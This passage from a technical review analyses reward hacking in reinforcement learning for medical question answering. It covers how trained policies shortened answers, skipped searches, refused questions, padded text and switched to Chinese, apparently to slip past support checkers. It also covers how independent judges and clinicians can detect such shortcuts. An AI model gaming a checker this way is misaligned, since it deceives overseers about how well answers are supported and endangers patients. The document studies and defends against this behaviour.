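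Better training data can improve a checker without making it larger. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of good and bad answers to questions with retrieved passages. Their best model, with 24 billion parameters, chose the better answer in 75.2% of test pairs, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model of similar size. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, improved a small NLI model by adding training examples, subtracting the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, and averaging 15 slightly different predictions. These changes raised the chance that it scored a supported text above an unsupported one from 79.8% to 83.2%. Both results come from fixed tests, so they don't show how accurate the checkers would remain when used as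 rewards.

The type of checker may matter as much as its accuracy, though neither checkers that write out their reasoning first nor those that give a verdict directly are safe against every kind of error. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a direct-verdict checker, whose reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Ji and colleagues' small medical classifier also gives direct verdicts. But so did the models that relied on shared words in 2019, and Ramprasad and Wallace found that contentless sentences inflated the scores of specialised checkers more than those of GPT-4o-mini.

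### Several checkers

Combining checkers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a claim in the worked example must pass three checkers. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate for ordinary unsupported claims falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the acceptance rate for supported claims falls from 95% to 86%. If all three share the blind spot, 73% of the claims that exploit it still pass all three, or more if the checkers tend to err on the same claims.

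Real judges share errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. They add that nobody has tested the methods for combining such judges in reinforcement learning.

How a system combines verdicts also affects which wrong answers it accepts. Huang and colleagues applied a rule first and asked a language model only about the answers the rule rejected. This recovered correct answers and raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% with the original language model. But an answer passed if either checker accepted it, so the rule could not block the language model's false positives. The fine-tuned checker that the policy exploited was used in the same way.

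### Retraining the checker

Developers can also collect false positives and train the checker to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics study in which researchers searched for text that fooled a judge and then fine-tuned the judge on it. The average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found text that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so developers would probably have to repeat the process as the policy changes.

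Training the checker on the policy's own answers would target the faults the policy exploits, but those answers need correct labels. In medicine, this means paying clinicians or relying on a stronger model that may share the checker's faults. The policy may also start exploiting a fault that the new examples don't cover. Ji and colleagues, for example, saw a policy switch languages and so avoid an English-only checker.

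Another option is to use a trusted checker for some of the training steps. In the experiments with planted faults that Gupta and Joshi review, using one at every tenth step was enough to make a permanent stall temporary. Preventing a complete collapse required one at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the fault.

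## A medical case: each fix exposed another shortcut

Each time Ji and colleagues changed the reward or the prompt to stop a shortcut in the medical system that answered the psoriasis question, they found another. The changes in behaviour were large, but the researchers' explanation for them is much less certain.

### One reward, four checkers

Ji and colleagues took their 1,513 training questions from three collections. MedRedQA contains health questions that clinicians answered on Reddit, LiveQA-Med contains questions from the public to the US National Library of Medicine, and PubMedQA contains research questions. To compare checkers, the researchers kept the retriever and reward weights fixed and changed only the source of the verdicts.

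| Checker | How it extracts claims | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | splits the answer at full stops | compares the probabilities that Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, gives to the three labels |
| MedNLI classifier | splits the answer at full stops | uses a small biomedical model trained to classify pairs of sentences |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini rewrites the answer as single facts | same as the log-probability checker |
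| GPT | GPT-4o-mini rewrites the answer as single facts | GPT-4o-mini chooses a label |

The prompt for the GPT checker discourages neutral verdicts. A high support rate from this checker may therefore partly reflect its instructions.

### A checker that called nearly everything neutral

The log-probability checker labelled between 97% and 99% of claims neutral, so a supported answer earned no more reward than an unsupported one. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse.

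Collapse reduces only the support part of the reward signal to zero, although Ji and colleagues say it does this to the training signal as a whole. The policy could still earn more reward by matching the reference or following the format, and its BERTScore was 0.599, compared with 0.538 for the untrained model. They attribute the gain to software that kept the policy's output in the required layout by inserting a check after each search and answer.

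To find the causes of the collapse, they changed the checker one step at a time.

| Checker setup | Support rate |
|---|---|
| Log-probability checker, evidence cut to 256 tokens | 0% |
| Evidence limit raised to 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini also extracts the claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also gives the verdicts | 65.6–77.5% |
| MedNLI classifier, without these changes | 54.0% |

Raising the evidence limit increased the support rate under log-probability scoring from 0% to 35.7%. This counts against Ji and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is specific to that scoring method, which they based on the MedNLI classifier avoiding collapse without any of the changes. At 256 tokens, the checker received only one or two sentences of each passage, so many of its neutral verdicts may have been correct. If the MedNLI classifier accepted 54% of claims on the same shortened evidence, it probably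 accepted some of them wrongly. Nobody labelled the claims by hand, so the support rates don't show which checker was more accurate.

The hybrid checker's results don't fit the sequence either. The checker combines GPT-4o-mini's claims with log-probability scoring, as in the third row, but its support rate is 75.8% in the main results and 37.5% in that row. The higher figure may come from a different evaluator or from answers written after training.

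Ji and colleagues also argue that the collapse wasn't due to a weak model, since Meditron had reached 81.2% accuracy as a checker. That figure comes from an earlier paper by the same group. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three medical models to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, and Meditron was the least accurate of the three. Its F1 score was 92.9 on neutral claims but only 46.3 on entailed claims and 23.4 on contradicted ones. Its overall accuracy reached 81.2% only because most of the test claims were neutral, and a model that called every claim neutral could also have done well. Meditron's weakness at recognising support may therefore have contributed to the collapse. The scores still support the broader point that a checker can have high accuracy and be useless as a reward.

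Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of that point. If the reward varies little among the answers a policy is likely to give to the same question, training is slow, even if the reward ranks every pair of answers correctly. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large. They also prove that the same reward can vary widely for one policy and hardly at all for another.

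Developers can therefore look for collapse before training by sampling several answers to each of some questions from their own policy. If the checker's verdicts hardly differ between answers to the same question, the policy won't learn much about support from them.

### Short answers, no searches and Chinese

The GPT checker did not collapse, but the policy trained with it took a series of shortcuts.

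| Training setup | What the policy did | What Ji and colleagues changed next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT checker alone | average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters | added the format penalty |
| With format penalty | answers grew to 216 characters, but 98% of samples contained no search | added 0.1 to the reward for searching |
| With search bonus | 96.6% searched, but answers shrank to 141 characters | set budgets for searches, checks and turns |
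| With budgets | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | added "Always respond in English" to the prompt |
| With English instruction | answers were in English | nothing further |

The budgets depend on how difficult a question looks. A program scores difficulty from features such as the question's length, clinical keywords and words like "why" or "how". The psoriasis question would count as easy, so the policy would get one search, one check and three turns. A hard question gets four searches, three checks and seven turns.

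Ji and colleagues' training plots show all three kinds of shortcut in a single run without any of the fixes, although they report that each fix exposed the next shortcut. The checker's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers became short at about step 60, searches fell at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. The policy therefore searched less even without a format penalty, and began using other languages even without a search budget. The fixes may have made these changes larger or brought them on sooner, but the published results don't distinguish between the two.

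Pham and colleagues provide better evidence that a fix can cause a new shortcut. Their policy refused no questions after plain GRPO, but refused almost two thirds of them after training that penalised copying.

The order of events in the run also makes reward hacking harder to establish. If the checker's reward had already levelled off when the answers became shorter, shortening them can't have raised it much. But the two events were only about ten steps apart in one run, and individual short answers could still have scored higher than the others in their group.

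The starting average in the fall from 394 to 130 characters may be wrong. Ji and colleagues describe 394 as an average, but it's also the exact length of their example answer from the policy trained with the log-probability checker.

### Why a short answer can earn more

The reward formula explains why training could favor short answers. The calculations below use Ji and colleagues' formula, r_base × (1 + φ), without the format penalty. Ji and colleagues did not provide these calculations.

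The base is the weighted sum of exact match, token F1 and the format score. A free-text answer almost never matches the reference exactly. If its F1 is 0.2 and it has at least 80 characters, its base is

0.583 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.167 × 1 = 0.217

The format score supplies about three quarters of this and depends only on length. Because φ multiplies the whole base, about three quarters of what the policy earns for supported claims also depends on reaching 80 characters. Cutting an answer from 394 characters to 130 does not lower the format score.

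Suppose a long answer has four claims and a short answer has one. With full confidence in every verdict, the rewards would be as follows.

| Constructed answer | F1 | Base | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims, all entailed | 0.2 | 0.217 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Four claims, three entailed and one contradicted | 0.2 | 0.217 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| One entailed claim | 0.1 | 0.192 | 1 | 0.38 |
| One entailed claim that shares no words with the reference | 0 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.33 |

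The long answer still earns the most if every claim has support. But a single contradicted claim lowers its reward by 0.13, while halving F1 lowers the reward by only 0.05. Even a supported one-line answer that shares no words with the reference earns more than the long answer with one contradicted claim.

Ji and colleagues explain the short answers by saying that fewer claims mean fewer contradictions. Making fewer claims does reduce the number of contradictions, but φ is an average, so a shorter answer raises φ only if the policy drops its riskier claims.

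The format penalty doesn't prevent this either, because it applies only to answers that are under 50 characters or lack the required markers. The average lengths, 130 and 141 characters, are well above that limit. The penalty may have raised the average by removing a group of very short answers, but Ji and colleagues don't show how the lengths were distributed.

A length target closer to the reference answers would make short answers less rewarding. *MedRAGChecker* reports a median reference length of 35 words in PubMedQA, 56 in MedRedQA and 88 in LiveQA, while 80 characters is about 13 words. However, a higher target would also reward padding.

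### Multiplying support by correctness, or adding it

Ji and colleagues multiply support by the base because they expect a sum to reward wrong answers that contain supported claims. The table below compares their formula with the sum r_base + φ. A wrong answer here has at least 80 characters and shares no words with the reference. These figures are again constructed.

| Answer | Base | φ | Product | Sum |
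|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, every claim entailed | 0.167 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Exact match of at least 80 characters, neutral | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct free text with F1 of 0.5, neutral | 0.292 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Wrong, every claim contradicted | 0.167 | −1.5 | −0.08 | −1.33 |

The exact match earns less than the wrong but supported answer with the sum, but three times as much with the product. Even with the product, however, the correct free-text answer earns slightly less than the wrong one, and medical answers of several sentences are nearly always free text.

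The product also penalises contradictions least when the answer is wrong. Changing every verdict from neutral to contradicted lowers the reward by 0.25 for the wrong answer and by 1.5 for the exact match. This is strange for medicine, where a wrong answer that also contradicts the evidence is probably the most dangerous kind.

GRPO removes much of the remaining difference. Suppose all the rollouts for a question have the same base b. The product then gives each one b + bφ, and the sum gives b + φ. After GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, both formulas give the same advantages. The base varies little in free-text answers, so the choice between a product and a sum may hardly affect training.

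Adding the rewards for grounding and correctness doesn't necessarily lead to supported but wrong answers. EvidenceRL does this with twice as much weight on grounding, yet Tamo and colleagues report that both improved. For the smallest Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell almost fivefold.

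Diagnoses that were wrong but supported by the evidence were common enough for the policy to exploit. If the published categories cover every diagnosis, these errors made up about a third of the model's diagnoses before training. Unlike the system by Ji and colleagues, EvidenceRL asks for five ranked diagnoses, which leaves less room for omission. Its correctness score also compares each diagnosis with the recorded ones by meaning, so it can separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly than token F1 can.

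### Why the policy might stop searching

It isn't obvious why a support reward would lead a policy to stop searching. Without evidence, a strict checker should label every claim neutral, so φ would be 0. A policy that skipped the search would then lose the chance to double its reward.

GPT-4o-mini may have relied on its own knowledge to accept claims when there was no evidence, especially since its prompt discouraged neutral verdicts. This is a guess because Ji and colleagues don't report its verdicts on answers produced without a search.

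The format penalty is another possible explanation, because each search adds a turn and another chance to lose the required layout. Suppose a search raises φ from 0 to 0.5, which takes the reward from 0.217 to 0.325. If the answer then lacks its markers, the reward is −0.5 instead. Searching raises the expected reward only if it increases the risk of missing markers by less than about 13 percentage points. An increase of that size is plausible, because 41% of the outputs lacked the markers when the researchers trained a policy to search without the automatic checks. If this is what happened, the format penalty helped cause the next shortcut.

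The search bonus of 0.1 is almost half of a typical base of 0.217, so it's unsurprising that the policy began to search again. A search earns the bonus whether or not the policy uses the results.

Policies trained with the other checkers also skipped searches. The one trained with the MedNLI classifier, which Ji and colleagues describe as stable, made no searches on any of the 85 questions in a fifth test set, MEDIQA. With budgets in place, it averaged 0.30 searches per question on the main tests, close to the GPT-trained policy's 0.31.

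These low search rates make the support rates hard to interpret. The GPT-trained policy averaged 0.31 searches per question, so it retrieved evidence for at most 31% of the questions, yet its reported support rate was 88.2%. On MEDIQA, the researchers recorded support as 0% when the policy didn't search. They must have treated unsearched questions differently here, either leaving them out or accepting claims without evidence.

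### The switch to Chinese

After the search budgets were in place, 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese, even though the training data were in English. Ji and colleagues say that Chinese answers earned about as much token F1 as English ones while avoiding being marked as contradictions by a checker with an English prompt. The similar F1 is unlikely, because a Chinese answer shares almost no words with an English reference.

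Losing F1 would lower the reward only a little, however. With an F1 of 0 and full support, a Chinese answer earns 0.33, slightly more than an English answer with an F1 of 0.2 and a φ of 0.5. Switching to Chinese could therefore raise the reward if it made the checker much more lenient. But GPT-4o-mini can read Chinese, and Ji and colleagues don't report its results on the Chinese answers separately. They could test their explanation by translating those answers into English and checking them again. If measured support fell, switching to Chinese had probably let unsupported answers pass the checker.

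Other research shows that reinforcement learning can lead models to switch languages even when there is no support checker. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), models from different stages of training worked on mathematics problems, and those trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers mixed English and Chinese the most. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained this way on Chinese or German questions never kept to the training language in their reasoning, and forcing them to do so made them less accurate.

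These studies mostly concern mixed languages in reasoning, whereas the medical policy wrote whole answers in Chinese. In the run with the MedNLI classifier, the same base model stayed in English, which is some evidence that the checker mattered. But there was only one run for each checker, so chance could explain the difference.

Adding an English instruction and retraining from the start removed the Chinese answers. The reward formula hadn't changed, so any advantage of writing in Chinese should have remained. The instruction probably made Chinese rollouts so rare at the beginning that GRPO had almost none to reinforce.

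Another option is to reward the model for using the right language. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose outputs had mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Its developers added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found that the question, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, which nearly eliminated the mixing.

Such a reward can create another shortcut if the language detector is crude. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model whose reward combined a language check with a judge's score for its reasoning. The model included enough words in the required language to pass the check but kept many English and Chinese words in its reasoning.

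### Does a moderate signal beat a strong one?

Ji and colleagues measure the strength of a checker's signal by its support rate. They call the MedNLI classifier's signal moderate, at 54.0%, and the GPT checker's signal strong, at 86.1%. They conclude that the moderate signal trains a better policy because the strong one leads to shortcuts.

Their main evidence is a BERTScore of 0.600 for the MedNLI-trained policy and 0.591 for the GPT-trained one. They accept that a gap this small could be noise in the evaluation. The MedNLI-trained policy scored higher on all four test sets, but the difference could still be due to chance in training, because the same two policies produced all the answers.

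They trained each policy with only one random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training in another field, found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

Two policies in the medical experiment give a rough idea of how noisy its scores are. With the search budgets on, the policy trained with the collapsed checker had a BERTScore of 0.605. Another policy received the same kind of automatic checks, but with α set to 0 so that the verdicts didn't affect its reward, and it scored 0.576. The collapsed checker also barely affects the reward, so the two policies were trained with nearly the same reward, but their scores differ by 0.029. The text of the verdicts in the policy's input may explain part of this difference, which is three times the difference between the moderate and strong checkers.

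The other models don't support the claim either. For Qwen3-4B, Ji and colleagues report different results in two places, so the table gives both.

| BERTScore by training checker | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.594 |
| MedNLI classifier | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.591 |
| Hybrid | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.542 or 0.555 |
| GPT | 0.591 | 0.437 | 0.582 or 0.565 |

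The log-probability checker gave the highest or nearly the highest score on every model, although it provided almost no support signal on at least two of them. On Llama, the MedNLI classifier also did worse than the hybrid checker, despite its lower support rate (49.4% compared with 72.0%). Llama scored very low with the GPT checker because half of its outputs lacked the required markers, not because of shortcuts.

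Ji and colleagues also varied α, the checker's weight in the reward. They expected the GPT-trained policy to get steadily worse as α rose and the MedNLI-trained policy to stay about the same.

| α | MedNLI: BERTScore | GPT: BERTScore | MedNLI: support rate | GPT: support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 | 46.4% | 74.3% |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 | 32.1% | 88.6% |

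Neither prediction came true. Both policies scored best at α = 1, and the MedNLI-trained policy varied more. At the other two settings, the GPT-trained policy had the higher BERTScore. Doubling the weight of the MedNLI classifier lowered the support rate from 54.0% to 32.1%, although a support reward should raise it.

Some of this variation probably comes from chance. If all the rollouts in a group have the same base, α cancels out of GRPO's advantages, as does the choice between a product and a sum. Changing α still alters the balance between support and the format penalty, but it's hard to see why that would produce such uneven results.

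The strongest evidence for the MedNLI classifier is that its policy did better on other measures. Its average token F1 was 0.215, compared with 0.184 for the GPT-trained policy, and its accuracy on MIRAGE, a medical benchmark, was 58.3%, compared with 52.1%. The GPT-trained policy's F1 was also below the untrained model's 0.191. These gaps suggest that the MedNLI-trained policy was better, although they come from the same single runs. With every fix in place, a GPT-trained policy reached a BERTScore of 0.601 and an F1 of 0.203, which closed most of the F1 gap.

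Even if the MedNLI-trained policy is better, the reason may be that its checker distinguishes more between claims, rather than that its support rate is moderate. Suppose each claim is either entailed, scoring 1, or neutral, scoring 0. The variance of the scores is then about 0.25 at a support rate of 54% and 0.12 at 86%. Razin and colleagues would expect a reward that varies more within each group to train the policy faster, which could explain the better policy without involving shortcuts.

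*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. This result sounds similar, but accuracy differs from support rate. A checker can have a moderate support rate because it's inaccurate or because only half the claims have support.

### A strong signal without the shortcuts

Qwen3-4B shows that a strong signal doesn't always lead to shortcuts. When Ji and colleagues trained it with the MedNLI classifier, its support rate was 85.3%, almost the same as for Qwen2.5-7B with the GPT checker. But it kept to the required format, and its F1 was 0.217. They suggest that a smaller model can reach fewer shortcuts, and conclude that signal strength depends on the policy as well as the checker.

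They also say that the classifier's support rate rose from 54.0% to 85.3% on the same pairs of claims and evidence. This can't be right, since the same classifier would give the same verdicts on the same pairs. The two policies must have written different claims or retrieved different evidence. Qwen3-4B may have written better-supported answers, in which case its high support rate was not a warning sign.

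A developer therefore can't tell from a support rate whether a policy is likely to take shortcuts. The rate depends on both the checker's leniency and the quality of the answers.

### Who measured the support

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini supplied the GPT-trained policy's reward and also measured its support rate. They offer three replies.

They compare the practice to using token F1 as both a reward and a test score. But F1 has a fixed definition, so a policy can't make the program miscount shared words, whereas training can make wrong verdicts from a language model more common.

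They also call entailment an objective judgement that doesn't depend on training. *MedRAGChecker* casts doubt on this. Given the same claims and evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on 96.2% of labels for PubMedQA but only 68.9% for LiveQA and 32.1% for MedRedQA. On MedRedQA, Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.13. Two of the three collections used for training therefore contain many claims whose verdict depends heavily on the judge.

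The choice of judge could change the average reward from negative to positive. For one model's answers on MedRedQA, GPT-4.1 labelled 32.0% of claims entailed and 48.0% contradicted, while GPT-4o labelled 14.0% entailed and 4.5% contradicted. If every verdict had full confidence, φ would average about −0.40 with GPT-4.1 and +0.07 with GPT-4o.

Finally, they argue that support rates ranging from 0% to 100% show that the measure is hard to optimise trivially. The range doesn't show this, because the 0% came from a checker that recognised almost no support, and the 100% came from a policy trained with the same checker that scored it.

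The support rate of the MedNLI-trained policy is also uncertain, because it is 54.0% in the main results but 80.1% in the comparison of search budgets. The second figure may be a copying error, since the same row also repeats the BERTScore and format rate of the policy trained with the log-probability checker. Alternatively, the 54.0% could come from the classifier and the 80.1% from GPT-4o-mini. If so, scoring the moderate and strong policies with the same checker would shrink the gap between them from 32 percentage points to six.

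Ji and colleagues are more convincing when they say that neither the choice of seed nor small errors could explain the contrast between 97% neutral verdicts and 54% entailed ones. Their evidence for the shortcuts is also stronger than their explanation, because a program can count characters, searches and Chinese answers without judging whether a claim has support. Repeating the run without fixes, using several random seeds, would show whether the same shortcuts appear reliably and in the same order.

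## Detecting shortcuts with independent evaluation

A policy that has learned to exploit a checker also scores well when the same checker tests it. Ji and colleagues did not rule this out, because they used GPT-4o-mini both to reward a policy and to measure its support rate. An independent evaluator avoids the problem because its verdicts played no part in training, but evaluators vary in how independent they are.

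### Four degrees of independence

The training checker is not an independent evaluator. If it wrongly accepts a kind of claim during training, it will accept the same kind of claim in the test. It can still show that training failed, for example when the reward doesn't rise, but a high score from it is weak evidence that answers are supported. Penalties that are also used as test scores, like those of Tarek and Beheshti, have the same weakness.

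Evaluating with a second checker built on similar data is slightly better, because it can catch a fault specific to the first, but a fault in the shared data or design probably affects both. Pham and colleagues, for example, rewarded their policies with one checker from the MiniCheck family and counted supported sentences with another. In their earlier work on MedRAGChecker, Ji and colleagues trained three small medical checkers on GPT-4.1's verdicts. GPT-4.1 had also extracted the claims, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their evaluation partly circular.

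To reduce the circularity, they added a database of medical facts. In their example, a checker gives a 93% probability that the retrieved passages support "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", because they don't mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction. Combining the checker with the database lowers this to 18%. But an independent database can still be wrong. One that covered 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims raised the share of claims labelled contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, while one that covered 94.2% lowered it to 25.2%. A database also tests whether a claim is true, not whether the retrieved passages support it.

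A judge from another model family is less likely to share the training judge's accidental faults, such as a phrase that always triggers acceptance, but it can still share broader weaknesses. Coman and colleagues report results from a benchmark in which a judge must pick the better of two answers in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. On pairs where the worse answer included more than the question asked for, Llama-3.1-70B scored 15.7%, DeepSeek-R1 20.4% and OpenAI's o1 15.3%. Either the judges tended to choose the wordier answer, or they barely distinguished the two and chose by position. In both cases, replacing one of these judges with another would not have exposed a policy that pads its answers. On pairs that tested support, o1 scored 84.4%. The questions were not medical, and newer judges may do better.

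Clinicians are the most independent evaluators because the policy had no chance to adapt to their mistakes. They can recognise a wrong dose or a missing warning that a model overlooks. But they can read only a few answers, and they disagree with one another. They also judge only what the developers ask about. If asked whether the passages support each sentence, a clinician will rightly accept copied and vacuous sentences, and won't report a claim the answer left out.

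Agreement between two judges doesn't rule out shared errors. With yes-or-no verdicts, two judges who are both wrong about a claim always agree about it. If each is wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of claims and are both wrong about 1%. If they instead make the same errors, they agree on every claim and are both wrong about 10%. A policy can then write more claims that both judges wrongly accept, without lowering either judge's score.

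*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models give too much weight to evidence from the same trial when they verify medical claims, an error that judges may share.

### When the reward and the independent score diverge

The basic sign of hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent score levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

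In a newer medical example, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice exam questions without retrieval or answer labels. A second model estimated the probability that each reasoning step was correct. The reward was the mean of these probabilities in one run and the lowest in another.

When the reward was the mean of the step scores, it approached 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. When the reward was the lowest step score, it levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. A policy can raise the mean by adding easy steps without improving a bad one. If two steps score 0.9 and 0.3, their mean is 0.6. Adding four easy steps that score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.8, but the lowest score stays at 0.3.

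Pham and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared methods using a single support reward. Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty raised the average reward from 83.5 to 92.7, but coverage of the reference answers fell from 45.0% to 42.0%. Authored-Sentence Credit raised the reward only to 90.6, but increased coverage to 46.8%. A developer who chose the policy with the higher reward would have chosen the less informative one.

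Developers can also record a support score without rewarding it. Chen and colleagues did this in the MedAgent-R1 run that rewarded only correct answers, and the support score fell steadily as accuracy rose. In the run with the full reward, both rose and levelled off by about step 800 of 1,000, but the higher support score is weaker evidence of better-supported answers because it was part of the reward.

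An independent score that levels off isn't conclusive evidence of a shortcut. It can level off because few errors remain, or because the judge can't detect further improvement. The score can also improve while the policy takes a shortcut. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, trained with the copy penalty, made fewer errors but refused most questions.

### Averages that hide the damage

An independent judge can detect a loss of support, but averaging its scores can hide that loss. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate each answer from 0 to 5 on five qualities and used the mean as an overall reliability score.

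| Quality | Imitation only | Reward for correct answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved three qualities by a total of 1.68 and worsened two by a total of 0.53, so the average of the five rose by 0.23. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the policy had become more reliable, although its fabrication rate had nearly doubled. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 3.58 to 3.62 while the fabrication rate doubled.

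Equal weights may also count one improvement several times, because a policy that finds the right answer more often is likely to score higher on correctness, relevance and consistency together. This can distort comparisons between systems. Search-R1 has a higher average score than Self-RAG, another retrieval method (3.72 versus 3.52), but about twice the fabrication rate (25.2% versus 12.5%).

The overall HealthBench score similarly hid uneven results. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, the overall score rose from 55.8 to 60.2, but safety barely changed (50.5 to 51.3) and communication fell from 57.2 to 55.1.

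The lowest score in the table fell from 3.10 to 2.82, so reporting it would have exposed the damage. But reporting the lowest score can hide smaller losses. If factual support had fallen only from 3.25 to 3.11 and overclaiming had stayed at 3.10, the lowest score would not have changed. Setting a separate limit for each quality avoids this problem.

### Checking the judge in MedAgent-R1

These results depend on GPT-5.5's judgments, so Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a judge from another model family, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fabrication rates measured with Gemini were 17.2% after imitation, 32.5% after training on correct answers alone and 5.2% after training with the full reward, each less than one percentage point above the rate measured with GPT-5.5. The two judges agreed on 89.8% of a sample of 200 claims.

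Two physicians also judged 300 claims with citations, half from each of the policies trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 91.3% of the claims (κ = 0.82), and the physicians' κ with each other was 0.87. Most of the disagreements concerned small inferences. For example, a model might cite a warning against using a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30 to support the claim that a patient with a value of 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so GPT-5.5 probably overstates fabrication slightly.

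The agreement rates give a rough idea of how many errors the two judges share. Assume that the physicians are right and that Gemini also agrees with them on 91.3% of claims. If the judges' errors were independent, they would agree with each other on

0.913² + 0.087² = 0.84

or 84% of claims. They actually agreed on 89.8%. Each judge is then wrong alone about 5.1% of claims (half of 10.2%), and both are wrong about 8.7 − 5.1 = 3.6%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The samples differ, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a second judge probably adds less protection than its separate name suggests.

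Such errors are too few to explain the difference between the policies. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the physicians on about 26 of the 300 claims. Even if all 26 came from one policy, they would be 17% of its 150 claims, less than the 27-percentage-point gap in fabrication rates.

The physicians rejected 29.9% of the claims from the policy trained on correct answers alone and 5.2% of those from the fully trained one. These rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 31.8% and 4.7%, because the physicians' sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had labeled fabricated. It also excluded claims without citations, which count as fabricated in the automatic rate.

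The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the physicians rejected about 18% of the 300 claims, 91.3% agreement allows a κ of at most 0.75, not the published 0.82. A κ of 0.75 would still be good agreement.

A separate test with no automatic judge provides better evidence. Three physicians rated answers to 200 questions without knowing which policy had produced each answer. On a five-point scale for use of evidence, the fully trained policy averaged 4.32 and the one trained on correct answers alone averaged 2.87.

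### How well judges agree with clinicians

Other medical studies report similar agreement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) compared an automatic check of cited sources with doctors' verdicts on 284 pairs of statements and sources. *VeriFact* (2025) presents a system for a related task, checking summaries against patients' records rather than checking answers drawn from medical literature.

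| Study | Automatic check and clinicians' agreed label | Two individual clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| *VeriFact*, single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| *VeriFact*, whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Both papers conclude that the automatic check performs about as well as a clinician. But the comparison favours the automatic check, because matching an agreed label is easier than matching another clinician, who also makes mistakes. If two doctors are each right 92% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of pairs. The doctors' 85.2% agreement therefore suggests that each matches the right label about 92% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the automatic check. The *VeriFact* figures are also optimistic because they are the best among several settings of the system.

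In *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts judged whether cited references supported 200 clinical claims. GPT-4.1's verdicts had an F1 of 86.4% against the experts' majority vote and a κ of 0.79. Agreement may be lower on other kinds of text, so developers should measure it on their own system's answers.

Clinicians can disagree even when they have the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged the same five claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low after several rounds of changes to the task. Each expert had to give five labels per abstract and two per claim, which leaves more room for disagreement than a single yes-or-no verdict.

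Ji and colleagues also found that annotators agreed poorly when they rated whole answers for correctness and completeness, but better when they rated the quality of the extracted claims (κ = 0.67).

Their comparison of automatic verdicts with human ones is hard to interpret. On claims where adding the medical database changed the verdict, they report that annotators agreed with the new verdict 69.8% of the time and with the old one 63.4%. If one method accepts a claim and the other rejects it, a human label can match only one of them, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100%, but the reported rates add up to 133.2%.

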